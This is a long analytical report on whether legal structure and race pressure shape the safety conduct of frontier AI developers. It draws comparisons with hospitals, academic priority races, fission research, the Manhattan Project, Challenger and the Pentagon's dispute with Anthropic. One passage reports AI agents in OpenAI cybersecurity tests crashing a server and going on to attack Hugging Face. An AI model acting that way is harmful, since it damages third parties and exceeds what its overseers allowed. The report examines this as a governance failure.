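One remedy would be to pay staff in shares that they receive only if the company meets safety goals. The board would need a reliable measure of safety. A typical award also lasts three years, and some dangers may take much longer to appear. Another remedy is a bond that the company need not repay if it keeps to its mission. This would raise money without adding profit-seeking owners, but few investors are likely to want it.

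### Whether conduct differs between structures

Lévesque compares the three companies with each other and also compares OpenAI at different times, because it has changed its legal form twice. Lévesque finds that when money and mission conflicted, all of them, including the early OpenAI, favored their financial interests. If legal form had a strong effect, Anthropic and the early OpenAI should have chosen differently from Google.

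OpenAI's history strongly supports this view, because the need for money changed the structure itself. The directors created the for-profit subsidiary to attract Microsoft and removed the profit cap when SoftBank demanded it. In *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), the announcement of the report, Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken the mission further. Listings may also help outsiders hold companies to their word, through shareholder activism and the disclosures that securities law requires. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes Anthropic's listing as a test of its commitment and its filing as leaving the company "wiggle room".

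Safety grades also suggest that legal form has little effect. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first overall and in five of six areas. But Anthropic received only a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). OpenAI is controlled by a foundation, yet it did no better than Google DeepMind, a division of an ordinary corporation. Anthropic's small lead is hard to interpret because one of the six areas is governance, so a company may earn credit for its structure whether or not that structure changes its conduct. The institute also found that the largest developers had weakened important safety commitments.

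xAI is an example of how little a legal label can mean. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed it as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form that lets the state's attorney general sue a company that drifts from its mission. The next month CNBC reported that xAI had dropped that status in May 2024. Anyone who relied on it had been wrong for more than a year.

There is better evidence that OpenAI's safety committee has affected releases. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that he had met no pushback. An ordinary company could set up such a committee, but its shareholders could replace a board that let the committee cost them money. Neither Kolter nor OpenAI has disclosed how long the delays lasted, so they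 may have been minor.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony and checks 20 promises OpenAI made to the attorneys general. It rates the company as compliant with five and presumes compliance with eight more, for which there is little public evidence either way. It considers three potentially broken, including the promise to put the mission first on safety. In September the foundation appeared to have no staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board.

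The campaign's main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face. On June 27 OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to one of their tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 AI agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed the fault and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later, and the models went on to attack Hugging Face. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warnings. The committee's clearest power is to stop a release, but this accident happened during testing, before there was anything to release. In an abstract that LexBlog reprints, the legal scholar Andrew Muchin Goldblatt similarly argues that the whole structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers".

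### Whether Anthropic's design gives it different incentives

The legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg think structure matters. In *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), they distinguish two kinds of company under nonprofit control. One pursues a social mission through its business, as Anthropic does by trying to develop AI safely. The other earns money for a parent that spends it on good causes, as the brewer Carlsberg does for its foundation. They argue that OpenAI moved from the first kind to the second in 2025, when its foundation became a shareholder that could fund medical research and other philanthropy.

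Their argument implies that even unselfish directors could have a reason to hurry. In September the foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion. A delay that lowered OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the foundation about $2 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases. Anthropic's trustees have no such fund to protect. OpenAI's charter requires its directors to ignore shareholders' returns when deciding safety questions, but they can easily come to believe that a profitable release is also good for humanity.

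Eldar and Ørberg use this difference to explain why Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's terms while OpenAI was more accommodating. Their explanation fits, but the founders' beliefs are a simpler explanation that also fits. Anthropic's founders chose its structure because of what they already believed, and they still run the company. They might have refused the same contract even if Anthropic were an ordinary corporation. The structure's effect will be easier to judge once people who did not found Anthropic are in charge of it.

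Fried and Reiter argue that guardians of a mission who answer to nobody may do too much, and may even defeat their own purpose. Most critics, including Lévesque, worry that guardians will do too little. Fried and Reiter's precedent is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it gave an independent board the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed, and in 2022 it gave the partner the permanent right to sell the ice cream.

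They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors tried to remove Altman but lost their own seats. Several researchers with a reputation for caution, including Sutskever and Murati, later left to found competing companies. Two cases are too few to establish how often such boards fail, and the comparison leaves out what might have happened if the boards had done nothing. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. But the two scholars identify a real dilemma, because a provision like Anthropic's that lets investors remove guardians who do harm also lets them remove guardians who are doing their job.

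They add that guardians at one or two companies will bring society little benefit, because other developers will take up whatever profitable opportunities those companies decline. This applies the argument from competition to boards, and it would hold even if every trustee were wise and independent.

### Organisations founded to avoid commercial pressure

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company said it would build one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would protect this work from short-term commercial pressure. It is a for-profit company, so this protection depends on investors who are willing to wait. Its investors, including Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia, had put in about $3 billion by 2025, when they valued the company at $32 billion.

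By the end of 2025 the company had released no product, as it had promised, but it still had to compete for staff. Meta tried to buy the company that year and then hired its chief executive, Gross. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company might release its work gradually after all, partly because the public should see what powerful AI can do. That is a reasonable argument about safety, but gradual release would also suit investors who were tired of waiting.

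Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. It started with about $30 million from donors, including the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. LawZero is trying to develop what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. Such a system could block another AI's proposed action if it estimated that the chance of harm was too high.

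LawZero is a nonprofit with no shareholders, but it is also not a frontier developer. Its starting budget was about 6% of what Epoch AI estimates xAI spent on training Grok 4, and Anthropic now spends the equivalent of that budget on computing and infrastructure in about seven hours. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method on small models first, and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for larger ones. Much like OpenAI's founders in 2017, LawZero would then need capital, and its new funders could attach conditions.

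### Evidence from hospitals and nursing homes

Health care offers many more changes of ownership to study than AI does. *Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes* (Joynt, Orav and Jha, 2014) compared 237 American hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar ones that did not. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and by 0.4 points at the others. Death rates among patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, did not worsen at the converted hospitals relative to the others, and the converted hospitals did not treat a smaller share of poor patients.

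*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that private equity ownership of nursing homes raised short-stay patients' risk of death by about 11%. Nurse staffing also declined. Private equity firms usually borrow heavily to buy a company and aim to sell it at a profit within several years. Healthier patients tended to enter the homes these firms owned, so a direct comparison of death rates would have made the firms look better than they were. To account for this, the researchers relied on the fact that patients who lived closer to a private equity-owned home were more likely to enter it, for reasons that had little to do with their health.

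The two results are compatible. The hospitals changed their legal status, whereas many of the nursing homes were already for-profit and acquired owners with a stronger incentive to raise profits quickly. Together, the results suggest that an organisation's conduct depends more on how much the people in control gain from higher profits than on whether it is officially a nonprofit. If the same is true of AI developers, the distribution of equity deserves at least as much attention as the choice between a nonprofit and a public benefit corporation.

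The analogy between hospitals and AI developers has serious limits. A hospital's neglect mostly harms its own patients, and Medicare's records let researchers count the deaths. The worst harms from AI may fall on people who never used the product, and no comparable record exists. Doctors and nurses, unlike AI researchers, are also bound by professional licences and long-established standards of care, which may have protected patients when their hospital changed hands. AI developers may also fear that spending more on safety will let a rival make them obsolete within a few months, a risk hospitals don't face when they spend more on nurses.

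## The comparison with academic research

Scientists have raced one another for centuries to get credit for discoveries, even though university researchers have no shareholders to satisfy and usually have nothing to sell. This suggests that profit is not the main reason frontier AI developers hurry.

### How scientists earn credit

In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that he thought governed science. Scientists should share their findings (communism), judge a claim without regard to who made it (universalism), put knowledge ahead of private gain (disinterestedness), and test claims before accepting them (organised scepticism). Merton thought fraud was rare in science because other experts check the results, not because scientists were less selfish than other people. If he was right, the setting does more than character to keep scientists honest.

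Merton added in 1957 that a scientist who gives a discovery away keeps only the recognition for having made it. Most of that recognition goes to whoever publishes first, so scientists race for priority. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz fought over the invention of calculus. In the 1980s Robert Gallo and Luc Montagnier quarrelled so bitterly over the discovery of HIV that the American and French governments had to broker a settlement.

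Credit matters even to scientists who have no interest in fame. Hiring and grant committees often cannot judge specialist work, so they look at where a candidate has published and how often their work is cited. Houssard (2025) notes in *Towards Industrial Convergence* that universities and funders still rely heavily on such measures. A well-known paper helps a researcher win a post and a grant, which pay for the staff and equipment needed for the next paper. A laboratory therefore needs credit to stay open, much as an AI company needs capital.

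### Races to solve protein structures

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured how priority races affect the quality of research. In their model, a scientist who keeps working on a project improves it but runs a growing risk that someone else will publish first.

Suppose a project would earn 100 units of credit after a year's work, but only 80 after six months. A scientist with no rivals would take the year. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival will publish in the second half of the year, and that coming second earns 50 units. Waiting then earns 75 units on average, so the scientist does better to publish at six months. Waiting is better only if the chance of being beaten is below 40%. Promising projects attract the most rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will do the most important work least carefully.

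Structural biology offers an unusually good test because its results come with objective scores. Researchers work out the shape of a protein by firing X-rays at a crystal of it, then deposit the structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive records how fine the detail is, how well the structure fits data the researchers had set aside, and how many of its angles are physically implausible. Hill and Stein combined these measures into a quality index for 20,434 newly solved structures. They estimated each project's potential by predicting its citations from facts scientists knew beforehand, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein.

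Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60% more likely to end in a close race than projects at the 10th. Competing laboratories also finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months sooner. The resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move an average structure down to roughly the bottom quarter.

Adjusting for protein size and complexity reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, so differences in difficulty seem to explain little of it. The same lead scientist also produced lower-quality structures on high-potential projects than on others, which means the gap was not merely a result of careless scientists choosing important topics.

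Hill and Stein also compared the competing laboratories with structural genomics groups. These federally funded teams set out to solve as wide a variety of proteins as possible, and they published papers on only 19% of their structures, against 83% for other scientists. The quality of their work also fell as a protein's potential rose, but by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. These groups may have cared a little about being first, or important proteins may be harder to solve in ways Hill and Stein could not measure.

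| Comparison | Difference in working time | Difference in quality |
|---|---|---|
| High-potential and low-potential proteins, competing laboratories | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same comparison, relative to structural genomics groups | over 4 months shorter | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human and other proteins, competing laboratories | about 2 months shorter | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
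| Survey of 309 structural biologists: rival very likely or very unlikely | 6 months shorter | 3.4% lower score for planned checks |

Human proteins are no more complex than others, but they attract more competing teams because of their medical uses. In the survey, Hill and Stein told a random half of the scientists that another team was probably working on the same project. Those scientists expected to finish in 11 months, while the rest expected to take 17. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers found similar results in most of the other fields it covered. The answers are only statements of intent, but they agree with the archive data.

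Hill and Stein compared scientists who had a strong reason to be first with scientists who had a weak one, and their results show that a race can lower quality without the profit motive. Some of the difference in quality could still come from selection, if less ambitious scientists preferred to join the structural genomics groups. Hill and Stein put university and industry scientists together in the competing group, because both gain from publishing first, so their comparison doesn't test whether companies are more careless than universities.

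Speed alone did not cause the poor quality. The structural genomics groups deposited their structures more than a year sooner on average than their competitors, partly because they rarely stopped to write a paper and worked on simpler proteins. Unlike their competitors, they spent slightly longer on important proteins than on others.

Later versions by other scientists eventually closed about three-quarters of the quality gap. But these scientists usually had to repeat the experiment, and the first improvement took an average of 3.1 years. Hill and Stein estimate that this extra work has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion. Repair is possible because a poor protein structure stays in an archive until someone replaces it, whereas a dangerous AI model could do irreversible harm before anyone improved it.

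Structural biologists once had an informal custom that prevented such races. When somebody announced that they had crystallised a protein, other laboratories usually left them to solve it. The custom collapsed as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, and researchers now keep their projects secret. Some journals have tried treating a paper that narrowly loses the race as though it were new. If second place were worth 75 units in the earlier example, waiting would be worth 87.5 on average and the scientist would take the full year. Armstrong and colleagues' racing teams also take fewer risks when losing is less painful.

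### What companies and universities study

Rewards also influence which questions researchers ask. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six leading American universities. It examines 1,178 safety and reliability papers from a larger collection of generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025.

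The companies concentrated on testing models and on alignment (training models to behave as intended). Universities did far more of the influential work on ethics and bias. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities' were about high-stakes problems that arise once people use the models. The table shows the largest topics, with credit for each paper split among its authors' institutions.

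| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Accuracy | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |

Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities did, and about a third as large a share to misinformation. A profit-seeking company would plausibly make these choices, because customers notice wrong answers, while misinformation often harms people who never bought the product. However, the numbers are small and come from a keyword search of titles and abstracts.

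Universities neglect these subjects almost as much as companies do, and profit cannot explain that. Strauss and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot see how people use commercial models or where the models fail, because companies do not share those records. Academics may therefore avoid these subjects because they lack data. Universities also do not focus more on safety in general, at least by this measure, since it accounted for 12% of their generative AI papers and 16% of the companies'. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities partly to commercial incentives and partly to a philosophy that emphasises unlikely but catastrophic risks, which many of the founders held before they had products to sell.

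An earlier survey, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), looked more closely at which kinds of safety research companies find useful. It sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% concerned better ways of training models on human feedback, which also makes products more helpful, and 24% concerned interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model. None covered the risks of many AI systems interacting or ways to limit the harm from a model that its developer does not trust. The field has since moved on, but the study is still a useful record of what companies chose to publish before those problems became commercially urgent.

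Published papers are an incomplete guide to what companies know. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons for withholding safety research: publishing it may help competitors build better models or show criminals how to defeat a safeguard, and sometimes nobody has time to write it up. Strauss and colleagues found that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI. A university department would find such a rule hard to enforce, because its researchers need publications to get their next job.

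In Houssard's comparison of about 9,000 AI papers with public code, purely academic teams went on to formally publish 23.2% of their papers after posting a first version online, while purely industrial teams did so for 4.7%. The gap suggests that company researchers have less use for the credit that a journal confers. It doesn't measure secrecy, because all the papers were already public.

Companies also influence what academics study. Houssard found that teams of academic and industry researchers chose topics much as purely industrial teams did. Direct funding is probably a smaller influence. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) found that industry funded about 10% of the papers at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, while public and nonprofit bodies funded about 51%. The study counted only funding that authors acknowledged, so industry's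 true share may be higher. The prospect of a job at a company could also influence what a young researcher studies, and this would not appear in a paper's acknowledgements.

### Models built outside companies

A few universities and nonprofit institutes train their own large language models. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. According to *Apertus* (2025), the team's technical report, the centre granted them use of its Alps supercomputer. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014, makes a series of models called Olmo.

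Apertus and Olmo are far more open than commercial models. Many companies, including Meta and DeepSeek, have released a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so others can run it. The Apertus and Olmo teams also publish their training data and code, so other researchers can examine how the models came to behave as they do. This openness is close to what Merton meant by communism and organised scepticism.

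Their scale is much smaller. The table uses figures from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) for Apertus and Olmo, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The cost of Apertus is a rough estimate based on $2 per hour of chip use, the same rate used for the other two figures.

| Model | Developer | Hours of chip use | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Ai2 | 1.4 million | $2.75 million |
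| Apertus 70B | EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss supercomputing centre | 6 million | $12 million |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 246 million | $490 million |

The price of a training run leaves out much of the work of developing a model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that Ai2 also used about 4.9 million hours on Frontier, an American government supercomputer, to generate training data for Olmo 3. Frontier's chips are not directly comparable with the ones that trained the model, but the figure shows how much a nonprofit may depend on public equipment.

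Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) describes Olmo 3.1 as the best fully open model of its size. But a researcher leaving Ai2 wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the models had been influential "despite obviously being far from the frontier in performance".

### Values or a lack of computing power

Universities and nonprofits have not joined the race to build the most powerful models. That could be because they disapprove of it or because they cannot afford it.

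Events at Ai2 suggest that money matters a great deal. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in 2026 because he wanted to work at the frontier of large-scale AI. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The board had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of charitable donations. Some people who run nonprofit laboratories would evidently build larger models if they could, and those who most want to are likely to leave. The interim chief executive, Peter Clark, said that rapid progress could make the field lose sight of important longer-term work (Ai2, 2026). Ai2 had good reason to emphasise other goals after giving up on the largest models, but Clark's view is also consistent with its original purpose.

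Race pressure can reach a nonprofit through its funders. When the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to support Ai2's open models, the nonprofit promised that the work would "help ensure America's leadership in AI".

How these teams build their models is better evidence of their values. The Apertus developers left out data from websites that had asked AI companies not to collect it, even data collected before the owners asked, which left less text to train on. They evidently cared about owners' wishes and complying with the law, and a commercial developer with the same computing power might have kept the data.

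However, a developer can respect copyright and share its work openly without being cautious about dangerous capabilities. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and users can remove its safeguards. Openness does little harm while models are weak, and it lets outsiders find faults. If a university trained a model as capable as those of the leading companies, the academic habit of sharing everything could make that model more dangerous than one kept secret.

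Chesterman and Loy think universities cannot compete at the frontier and should not try. They think universities should instead judge the quality of research, keep knowledge open to checking, and act as a counterweight to private interests. This would use what academics do well but leave companies to decide what to build.

Academics who cannot build a dangerous model have had no chance to show whether they would hold one back. Physics and biology offer better evidence, because university scientists have led research in both fields, where a discovery could lead to many deaths.

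### Nuclear fission in 1939 and mirror life in 2024

German chemists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split. Leo Szilard saw at once that if each split released more than one neutron, the neutrons could split more atoms in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. On February 2, 1939, he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, who was likely to look for these neutrons, and raised the possibility of not publishing the results.

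Joliot-Curie, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski found the neutrons and published in *Nature* in March. Szilard had meanwhile persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi to delay publishing similar results in New York. The Americans proposed that everyone withhold such results, and several British physicists were willing. Joliot-Curie replied that the idea was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported related work. In April his team published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons for each split atom, which was too high but more than enough for a chain reaction. The agreement ended, and the New York group published too.

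Within a week of the April paper, German scientists had written to their government about uranium's military potential, and officials had called a first meeting. The Germans might well have reached the same conclusion without the Paris paper, since they had discovered fission.

Joliot-Curie had several reasons to refuse. He believed in open science, and he could not be sure that every other laboratory would stay silent. He had also lost a priority race in 1932, when he and his wife, Irène, produced neutrons without recognising them and James Chadwick received the credit for the discovery. He already had a Nobel Prize by 1939, so he did not need another result to secure his career. Money is a poor explanation, because his team applied for patents on nuclear energy that May but assigned the rights to a French public research fund.

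American physicists kept uranium research secret from 1940, before the Manhattan Project began. Journal editors sent papers on fission to a committee of scientists, which advised them whether to publish. By then the war in Europe had given the physicists a common enemy. The arrangement also protected their credit, because journals recorded the date each paper arrived. The first papers on plutonium appeared in 1946 with dates from 1941.

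Biologists faced a similar choice over mirror life. Many molecules in living things could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread without natural enemies. They asked researchers not to create one, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless there was compelling evidence that it would be safe.

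Some of the scientists who wrote the warning gave up their own plans, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who stopped working towards a mirror cell. Scientists discussed the warning at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. Scientists still disagreed about which research to restrict, because individual mirror molecules could make long-lasting medicines and don't pose the same danger as mirror cells.

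| | Fission, 1939 | Mirror life, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the feared result | Weeks | At least a decade, by the authors' estimate |
| Rivals | Several laboratories making the same measurement | Few groups, none close to success |
| What scientists would give up | Credit for a major discovery | A distant project, while most related work could continue |
| Political situation | War in Europe looked likely | No government known to be racing for it |

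Both groups worked mainly in universities and public institutes under a similar system of credit, so the academic setting alone cannot explain why one attempt at restraint failed and the other has so far held. The biologists acted before anyone was close to winning a race. They also gained credit for their warning, which appeared in one of the world's most prestigious journals, whereas Szilard was asking Joliot-Curie to give up credit and get nothing in return.

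Frontier AI has more in common with fission research in 1939 than with mirror-cell research today. Its developers are within months of each other's progress, the next result is valuable, and governments want their own side to have it first. The biologists' agreement not to make mirror cells has not yet faced those conditions, and it will be harder to keep if a laboratory comes within a few months of making one.

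## The comparison with government research

The American physicists who began withholding their fission papers in 1940 were soon working for their government, which could enforce secrecy and pay for research on a larger scale than any university could. Some people want governments to take over frontier AI for similar reasons. A government project has no shareholders, and voters can remove the politicians responsible for it. A government can also wait without falling behind anyone in its territory, because it can forbid them to go ahead. It has some reason to count harms that a company would ignore, since the bystanders hurt by a company's accident are often voters.

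The first argument against government development is that a government can't control its rivals abroad. A state that fears a foreign enemy may hurry as much as any company, and it can hide its mistakes from the voters who are supposed to judge it. Politicians also set deadlines for reasons that have little to do with whether the work is ready. No government is a frontier developer, so the best tests of these arguments come from older projects.

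### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs with British help, cost about $2 billion, or about $35 billion in today's money. Anthropic would spend more than that on computing and infrastructure in a year at its current rate. Profit was a minor motive in the Manhattan Project. The chemical company DuPont, which built the main plutonium works, accepted a fee of one dollar.

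The Manhattan Project grew out of the fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg captured papers showing that the Germans were far from building one, and Germany surrendered the following May. Yet Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder to speed it up than between the German surrender and the bombing of Japan.

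The war with Japan gave them a reason to continue, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, already saw the Soviet Union as a rival. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined to prevent a Nazi victory. In *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from his 1985 essay about leaving Los Alamos, he recalls Groves remarking at dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Rotblat was writing four decades later and did not vouch for the exact words, but Groves himself testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge.

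Rotblat asked to leave once he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. According to Holdren, in *Retrospective*, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds after the German threat ended. Before he left, security officers produced a file of allegations that he planned to spy for the Soviets. He refuted them, but the intelligence chief insisted that he tell nobody his real reason for leaving. He said instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his resignation could not influence anyone else.

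Other scientists who had joined because of Germany gave Rotblat several reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these scientists were a minority, and that most of their colleagues were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

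Some scientists did try to influence the decision to use the bomb. In June 1945 a committee of seven scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and ruin the chance of international control. The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. A few days later, four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, advised the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

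On July 17, the day after the first atomic bomb test, Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the detailed terms of surrender and still refused. Groves delayed the petition, and Truman probably never saw it. In a poll of 150 Chicago scientists that month, only 15% wanted to use the bomb in the most militarily effective way. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

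Voters had no say in the Manhattan Project because they did not know it existed. Harry Truman, who was investigating war spending as a senator, agreed in 1943 to stop asking about it and learned the details only after he became president. The prospect of answering to Congress later even gave officials a reason to press on. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who oversaw war production, warned President Roosevelt that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed.

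The Manhattan Project shows that a government programme can continue after the threat that justified it has gone, even when hardly anyone involved is seeking a profit. It is less useful as evidence that governments cannot stop such programmes, because the officials in charge did not want to stop. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought these weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, so the United States was giving up little. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme.

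### The Challenger launch

NASA, the civilian American space agency, worked largely in public. On January 28, 1986, its space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. Cold stiffens the rubber, so it fills the gap more slowly.

The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. The forecast was below freezing. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who supervised the boosters, objected strongly to the recommendation. One of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to confer. One told the head of engineering to take off his engineering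 hat and put on his management hat, and the four managers then approved the launch over their engineers' objections. Mulloy and his colleagues did not report the dispute to the senior NASA officials who gave the final approval.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol had changed its recommendation "to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol was the only supplier of the boosters, and it was negotiating its next contract while NASA considered adding a second supplier. So a profit motive contributed, but only because NASA wanted to launch. If NASA's managers had welcomed a delay, Thiokol would have had no commercial reason to overrule its engineers.

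NASA needed funding too. It had promised Congress a cheap shuttle that flew often, and it planned to go from nine flights in 1985 to 24 a year by 1990. Many people suspected that the White House wanted Challenger in orbit before President Reagan's State of the Union address, scheduled for the evening of the launch, but the commission that investigated the accident found no outside pressure to launch.

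In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's managers came to accept the risk gradually, through a process she called the normalisation of deviance, rather than knowingly gambling with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. The joint was not supposed to let hot gas damage the rings at all. When engineers found damage after a flight in 1981, they studied it, calculated that a safety margin remained and classified the risk as acceptable. They then judged later damage against this new standard. Each step followed NASA's rules, and after several years people in the programme saw the damage as normal, though the original designers would have considered it a failure.

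Thiokol's engineers had themselves signed many of those earlier judgements, which made their warning less persuasive. Their charts also did not prove that cold was to blame, because one warm launch had damaged the rings too. Nobody that night presented a comparison of all the flights by temperature. The commission later compiled one and found that the rings had shown damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below.

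Vaughan still thought the schedule mattered. In her account, pressure to keep flying had become so ordinary that nobody needed to order anyone to take a risk. An AI developer, whoever owned it, could come to take risks in the same way if it accepted slightly worse results in each round of safety tests.

Public accountability did have a large effect after the accident. The commission held televised hearings, and no shuttle flew for 32 months. A frontier AI company that stopped for that long would probably lose most of its customers. But the improvement did not last. When the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators again found that managers had grown used to a known fault while working towards a tight deadline.

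### The Pentagon's strategy on speed and risk

The American military buys frontier models from companies rather than training its own, but it can influence how quickly people use them and how much testing they do first. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy on January 9. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

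Hegseth did not define alignment. His sentence comes from a passage about how fast the department learns and adopts new tools, so he may have meant incomplete agreement among its offices rather than the alignment of AI models. Either way, he considered delay the greater danger. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid use, and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. He wanted suppliers to make their newest models available within 30 days of public release, which leaves the military little time for its own tests.

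The military's approach closely resembles the companies' response to race pressure. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael promising to "match the velocity of America's AI industry". Developers and officials warn that if the United States slows down, China will overtake it. The military, in turn, treats the developers' speed as the standard it must meet, so the military and the developers can each give the other a reason to hurry.

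### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's strategy also required new AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", which turned an existing disagreement with Anthropic into a public fight. In July 2025 the department had awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the department began asking Anthropic to remove all its restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two.

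Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, a Pentagon spokesman replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about who should decide. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military cannot plan around a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of an essential technology. The Pentagon's side also has a democratic argument, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's founders.

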